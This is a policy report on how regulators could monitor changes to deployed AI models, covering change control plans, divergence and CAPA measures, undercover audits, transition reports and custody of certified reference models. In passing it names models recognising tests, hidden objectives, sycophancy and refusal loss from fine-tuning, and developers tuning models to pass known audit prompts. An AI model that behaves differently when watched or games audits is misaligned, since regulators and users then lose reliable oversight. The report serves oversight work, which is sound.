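Medical regulators can approve some changes in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can release specified updates, within set limits, without a full reassessment. US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve such plans since December 2022. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan describes the intended modifications, gives a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA doesn't prescribe a divergence measurement.

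Britain has not yet written these plans into law. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes a February 2026 meeting of the UK's medical regulator with clinicians, companies and researchers. Participants tried out a draft flowchart for deciding whether a change to a medical AI product is significant. They concluded that nobody can decide this from the technical change alone, because a small change to a screen or a new group of patients may matter more than retraining. They also thought a plan shouldn't cover any change the manufacturer can't adequately monitor. The workshop's findings are not official policy and don't include a call for divergence measurements.

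Even so, a change control plan is probably the easiest place to introduce one, because the manufacturer and regulator already have to agree on limits. One product at the workshop uses a language model to summarise patients' records for doctors. Its plan could require the manufacturer to run the approved and updated versions on the same 1,000 records, and permit the update only if the share of summaries that omit an allergy rises by less than half a percentage point. A limit on KL divergence would be much harder to justify to a doctor, since most of the divergence might come from changes in wording.

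Such a plan can set limits on behaviour, but the manufacturer can't be sure in advance that an update will stay within them. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique that can bound the change in behaviour from a given amount of fine-tuning, and doubt one will appear soon. The manufacturer therefore has to test each update after making it.

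*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, surveys the wider problem, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. The report lists gaps, including drift detection, but doesn't require anyone to measure divergence.

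### Treating a changed model as a new one

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that regulators consider how far a modified general-purpose model's behaviour differs from the original's when deciding whether it counts as a new model. They offer two direct measures and leave policymakers to set the threshold for each. They wrote this framework for the European Commission's science service, but it isn't the Commission's position.

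Their preferred measure compares the models' capabilities. An evaluator scores each model on four broad abilities, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and adds up the absolute differences. If the original scores 3, 4, 3 and 2 and the modified model scores 3, 4, 2.5 and 3, the distance is 1.5. The measure captures broad changes and depends less on the choice of test questions than comparing individual answers does.

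But a model can become dangerous without becoming more or less capable. A fine-tuned model that stops refusing harmful requests or begins to flatter its users may score the same on all four abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities, but leave it to future work. Without such a profile, the measure is poorly suited to finding reward hacking or unsafe fine-tuning.

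The alternative is to compare answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement):

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models that give the right answers the same average probabilities as these two do. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

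A regulator who applied a fixed threshold to this score could class an unchanged but uncertain model as new. The cleaning-products example can be treated as a question with three options, where "No" is correct. The reference and the deployed model agree 49% of the time, and their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 / 2 = 48%, so CAPA is 0.019. But comparing the reference with an identical copy of itself gives only 0.043, because a score of 1 requires both models to be certain of every answer. Real tests would use many questions and give different figures, but the regulator would still have to compare the deployed model's score with the reference's score against itself.

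Testing every modified model is expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies such as the cost of the modification, the computation it used, or the amount and variety of its data. For each common method of modification, researchers would systematically vary these quantities on several models, measure the change in capabilities, and set thresholds only for proxies that predicted the change well. These proxies may not predict changes in safety. When Springer and colleagues trained two models on the same 100 mathematics problems, the training badly damaged one model's safety but hardly affected the other's.

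Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) object in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that the framework measures changes to a model without first defining the model. They define it as the trained weights and the architecture needed to use them. This makes a LoRA add-on part of the model, but the system prompt and temperature belong to the larger system. The altered system prompts behind the Grok incidents would therefore not have created a new model, however much the replies changed. Sun and colleagues don't claim to settle how large a change must be to create a new one, but their distinction means that a regulator who wants to protect users has to compare whole services as well as models.

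### Testing as an ordinary customer

Richter and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use their betting test, which compares behaviour scores and permits a stated amount of change, to audit a model they have certified. The regulator would pose as a customer, send prompts to the public service, and test whether its behaviour still matches the certified version's. The regulator needs only text from the service, and the developer doesn't know which requests belong to the audit. Realistic prompts might also keep the model from recognising a test, as Rao and colleagues note some models have done.

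However, different customers may get different versions of a model. CERRE describes how providers test updates by sending randomly selected users to a new version. If 10% of accounts get the new version, a regulator with one account has a 90% chance of missing it. With 30 accounts, the regulator has a 96% chance of getting it on at least one. The regulator would then have to analyse each account separately, because pooling the replies would hide the few that changed. It is also unclear under EU law whether such a trial counts as research or as the release of a modified system.

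Undercover testing works best for public chatbots, because a regulator can't sign up as an ordinary customer of a hospital's internal triage tool or a model that a bank has fine-tuned for its own staff. Even with a public chatbot, the regulator needs a certified version to compare it with, and the test covers only the behaviours it scores.

### A standard report on each change

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should explain a change in behaviour as well as measure it. It proposes a "transition report" for each important update, which would record what changed, where in the model it happened, what evidence links it to the update, and what could reverse it. The developer could use the report to decide whether to launch, and an outside auditor could use it to review a substantial modification.

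Their worked example is a small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They gave it 93 descriptions of urgent medical situations and counted how often it told the user to seek immediate help. For comparison, they fine-tuned a "placebo" model in the same way on correct advice.

| Model | Replies that recommend urgent care |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 10.8% |
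| Fine-tuned on correct advice | 36.6% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice, with one layer's activations replaced by the original's | 22.6% |

The placebo showed an increase, which could be chance, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the fall. To locate the change, the researchers compared the models' activations layer by layer and found the largest difference in the third-to-last layer. When they replaced that layer's activations with the original model's, they recovered about two-thirds of the lost recommendations. Doing the same in an early layer had no significant effect. They also traced one bad reply to similar training examples, which told people with heart attack symptoms to relax and wait.

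A regulator would need to avoid two weaknesses in this example. The researchers had set ten percentage points as the smallest change that would matter. They measured a fall of 18.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.6 to 29.0, which is strong evidence of a fall but doesn't quite establish that it exceeded their threshold. The original model also recommended urgent care in only 29% of urgent situations, so an update that matched it would still be unsafe. A transition report should therefore include a minimum standard as well as a comparison with the original model.

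Ciaperoni and colleagues consider the objection that measuring the change is enough, and reply that measurement alone can't predict the next failure or show how to repair this one. That is a good argument for asking developers to investigate, but a regulator wouldn't need to know which layer was responsible to stop this update, because the fall in recommendations from 27 in 93 to 10 is sufficient reason. The explanation also depends on someone first measuring the right behaviour. Here the researchers knew what to look for because they had trained the model to do it.

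An outside auditor could produce only part of such a report. Ciaperoni and colleagues repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B using only its replies. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice cut the model's urgent-care recommendations from 46.2% to 2.2%. Adding "but it's probably something serious" to each situation significantly increased the original model's recommendations but made almost no difference to the fine-tuned model's, which suggests that the bad advice had made it stop responding to warnings. But a placebo model, this time fine-tuned on creative writing, didn't respond significantly to the added words either. An auditor without a placebo would have attributed to the medical training an effect that may come from any fine-tuning. Customers can rarely train a placebo of somebody else's model.

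### Who keeps the reference model

All of these proposals need an approved version that somebody can still examine, and most chatbots don't have one. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems haven't gone through an initial conformity assessment, so there is no legal baseline to compare them with. A regulator would have to designate one, such as the version the developer tested for its launch safety report.

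| Who keeps it | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The weights never leave the company | The developer sees every audit prompt and could alter the reference |
| The regulator | Private tests at any time | The regulator has to run the model and protect valuable weights from theft |
| An independent custodian | Neither side controls the reference | Somebody has to pay for it, and both sides have to trust it |
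| Nobody, with an archive of replies instead | Cheap, and safe for the developer | The auditor can't ask the reference anything new |

If the developer keeps the weights, it can give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the file on the day of certification. A hash is a short string that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered the file. An inspector can later use it to check that the stored file is the certified one, but this doesn't prove that the public service runs that file. Replaying individual tokens with Token-DiFR could show whether it does, if the developer also shares its sampling seeds.

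An archive can hold enough reference replies for regular audits. A weekly audit of 500 prompts uses 26,000 replies a year, which at 400 tokens each would take up only tens of megabytes. But the regulator has to choose every prompt before the model changes. An archive made in early 2025 without any prompts in which users announced reckless plans would have been little help in investigating GPT-4o's flattery that April.

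Whoever keeps the weights also has to keep the system prompt, filters, sampling settings and serving software. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the model changed or one of these did.

When several systems work together, an auditor with a full copy of one of them may still miss a problem. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The provider of the first system updates it within an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system does not change, so its divergence on a fixed set of inputs is zero. But it now receives risk estimates that differ from those used to validate it, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. An auditor would find this only by running the same patients' data through both systems in sequence, before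 and after the update.

### Access and secret prompts

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Text or log-probabilities are enough to detect many changes, but finding out why a model changed usually requires access to its weights or training data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed.

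Under the AI Act, if a customer modifies a system in a way that makes the customer its new provider, the original provider must supply the information and technical access reasonably needed for the new assessment, unless it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE finds that the extent of this duty is still unclear, and that the customer has no direct duty to tell the original provider about the modification. The company that holds the reference model may therefore not know that anyone has changed the model.

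Some useful records contain private conversations, which a developer may not be free to share. An auditor can avoid this problem by writing its own prompts and comparing two models on them. The auditor could use real conversations only to decide which topics the prompts should cover. For that, the developer could supply the number of conversations on each topic, without any user's text.

If developers know the audit prompts, they can train a model to behave well on them. A prompt stays secret only until its first use, because the developer's servers receive every prompt the auditor sends. The auditor therefore needs a steady supply of new prompts, and either a reference model that can answer them or an archive of its answers large enough to use each prompt only once.

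Regulators have a strong reason to hold their own copy of the certified reference model, because querying the developer's copy can expose their covert tests. Suppose a regulator asks the developer's copy an unusual question, then asks the public service the same question from a disguised account. The developer can match the two queries and identify the account.

Developers also need protection from an unfair choice of prompts. The regulator could publish a hash of its prompt list before an audit and release the list afterwards. The developer could then confirm that the prompts were chosen before anyone saw the replies, and could repeat the test. The regulator would have to retire those prompts, but most would have lost their value after one use anyway.

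### The last release or the certified one?

Small changes can add up, as in the earlier example of five updates that each made a model slightly more sycophantic. If a regulator permits monthly updates that each differ from the previous version by up to 0.02 in total variation distance, the model could be 0.24 away from the certified version after a year.

KL divergence can accumulate much faster. If a behaviour score follows a bell curve and each of twelve updates moves its average by a tenth of a standard deviation, each version has a divergence of 0.005 nats from the previous one.

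| Direction of the twelve updates | Sum of the monthly divergences | Divergence from the certified version |
|---|---|---|
| All the same way | 0.06 nats | 0.72 nats |
| Each way at random | 0.06 nats | 0.06 nats on average |
| Six one way, then six back | 0.06 nats | 0 |

When all the updates shift the average in the same direction, it moves by a total of 1.2 standard deviations. KL divergence is proportional to the square of the shift, so the final divergence is 144 times that of one update. A regulator who added up the monthly figures would underestimate the final divergence by a factor of twelve.

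Total variation, Hellinger distance and Pacchiardi and colleagues' capability distance don't have this problem, because the distance from the certified version can never exceed the sum of the monthly distances. A regulator could therefore set a yearly limit of, say, 0.1 on that sum. This would work even after the certified version is no longer available, though errors in the monthly estimates would add up too. The limit is also strict, because an update that reverses an earlier one still counts toward it.

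If the certified version can still be run, the regulator should compare each release with it directly. Comparing each release with the previous one also helps identify which update caused a problem. Genuine improvements move a model away from its certified version too, so even an honest developer will eventually reach the limit on divergence. The regulator can then assess the model in full and make the new version the reference. If it changed the reference without that assessment, later comparisons would no longer show the accumulated change.

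Regulators have discussed how small updates accumulate but have not settled on a rule for it. Participants at the MHRA workshop strongly agreed that the problem needs explicit attention, but were unsure when a series of small updates makes a product new. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' burden. Comparing a product with its certified version would be a fairly low-effort way to decide whether it needs that check.

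### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose a regulator monitors 50 models that never change. If it tests each one weekly with a false-positive rate of 5%, it should expect 50 × 52 × 0.05 = 130 false alarms a year. If the weekly results are independent, each model has a $0.95^{52}$, or 7%, chance of getting through the year without a false alarm, so about 47 of the 50 models would have at least one.

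A test that stays valid however often the regulator checks it, such as the betting test, has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm about a given model. For 50 models, the expected number of false alarms is at most 2.5 over the whole monitoring period.

The difference affects how far a regulator can trust an alarm. Suppose five of the 50 models change by more than the permitted amount, and both methods catch all five. The weekly test also flags about 42 of the other 45, so only about one in nine flagged models has changed by more than the permitted amount. The betting test flags on average at most 2.25 of the other 45, so about two in three flagged models have changed by that much.

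The regulator could instead lower the weekly test's false-positive rate to 0.1%, which would result in about 2.6 false alarms a year. But separate weekly tests don't combine their evidence, so a small change that is never convincing in any one week could go unnoticed for years. The betting test carries its stake over from week to week and can eventually detect such a change, provided the bets still make money after allowing for the tolerance.

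A stake that has shrunk during a long quiet period takes time to recover, so the regulator may want to restart the test from time to time. Each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm for each model. With four fresh starts a year, the limit on expected false alarms across 50 models rises from 2.5 in total to 10 a year.

With 2.5 false alarms expected in total, there is also a good chance of at least one. To keep that chance below 5% across all 50 models, the regulator has to raise the stake at which an alarm goes off from 20 to 1,000. If a change makes the stake grow by 2% per prompt, the alarm then comes after 349 prompts instead of 152. The extra wait is reasonable if an alarm could take a product off the market.

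All these figures assume that an unchanged model stays within the tolerance. The regulator has to measure how much replies vary between honest services, for instance because they run on different chips, and set the tolerance above that variation. Otherwise there will be more false alarms than calculated.

### After an alarm

One participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what to do when a monitor detects an anomaly. A sensible first step is to repeat the test with new prompts. If the regulator with 130 false alarms a year repeated each of those tests once, about 6.5 would fail again by chance.

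If the second test also fails, the regulator can ask the developer what it changed and check the answer against the size and timing of the shift. New hardware or a new system prompt may explain the shift. If the developer says nothing changed, the regulator needs either access to the served system or a comparison of paired replies to find out what is different. Comparing paired replies can also show whether an announced update mostly changed formatting or something more serious, such as medical advice.

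A regulator's response should depend on what it finds. Participants at the MHRA's workshop thought it more useful to decide whether a change needs a full reassessment, a targeted review or lighter oversight than to label it significant. EU product rules already allow for this. According to CERRE, the Commission's general guide to those rules says a manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification hasn't affected.

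Divergence measurements could help an assessor identify which aspects of a system an update has changed. If an update changes how a hiring tool treats video interviews but leaves its scores for thousands of written applications the same, the assessor could concentrate on the interviews. The assessor would still have to test for rare failures and hidden triggers among the written applications, because a low average divergence doesn't rule them out.

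Suspending every update that raises an alarm would sometimes make users less safe, because an update may close a security hole or stop a new jailbreak, and restoring the old version would bring the problem back. The regulator could let an update that changes a model's tone continue while it investigates. But if a medical model has stopped sending people to hospital, the regulator should require the developer to restore the certified version at once. The developer can do this only if it has kept that version ready to run.

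Someone also needs the authority to give that order. In the EU, independent assessment bodies will handle reassessments, national authorities will enforce the high-risk rules, and the AI Office issues guidance. CERRE warns that their roles still need clarifying when a modified system operates across several countries. Without an agreed procedure, two national regulators could test the same update against the same reference and reach opposite decisions because they chose different tolerances.
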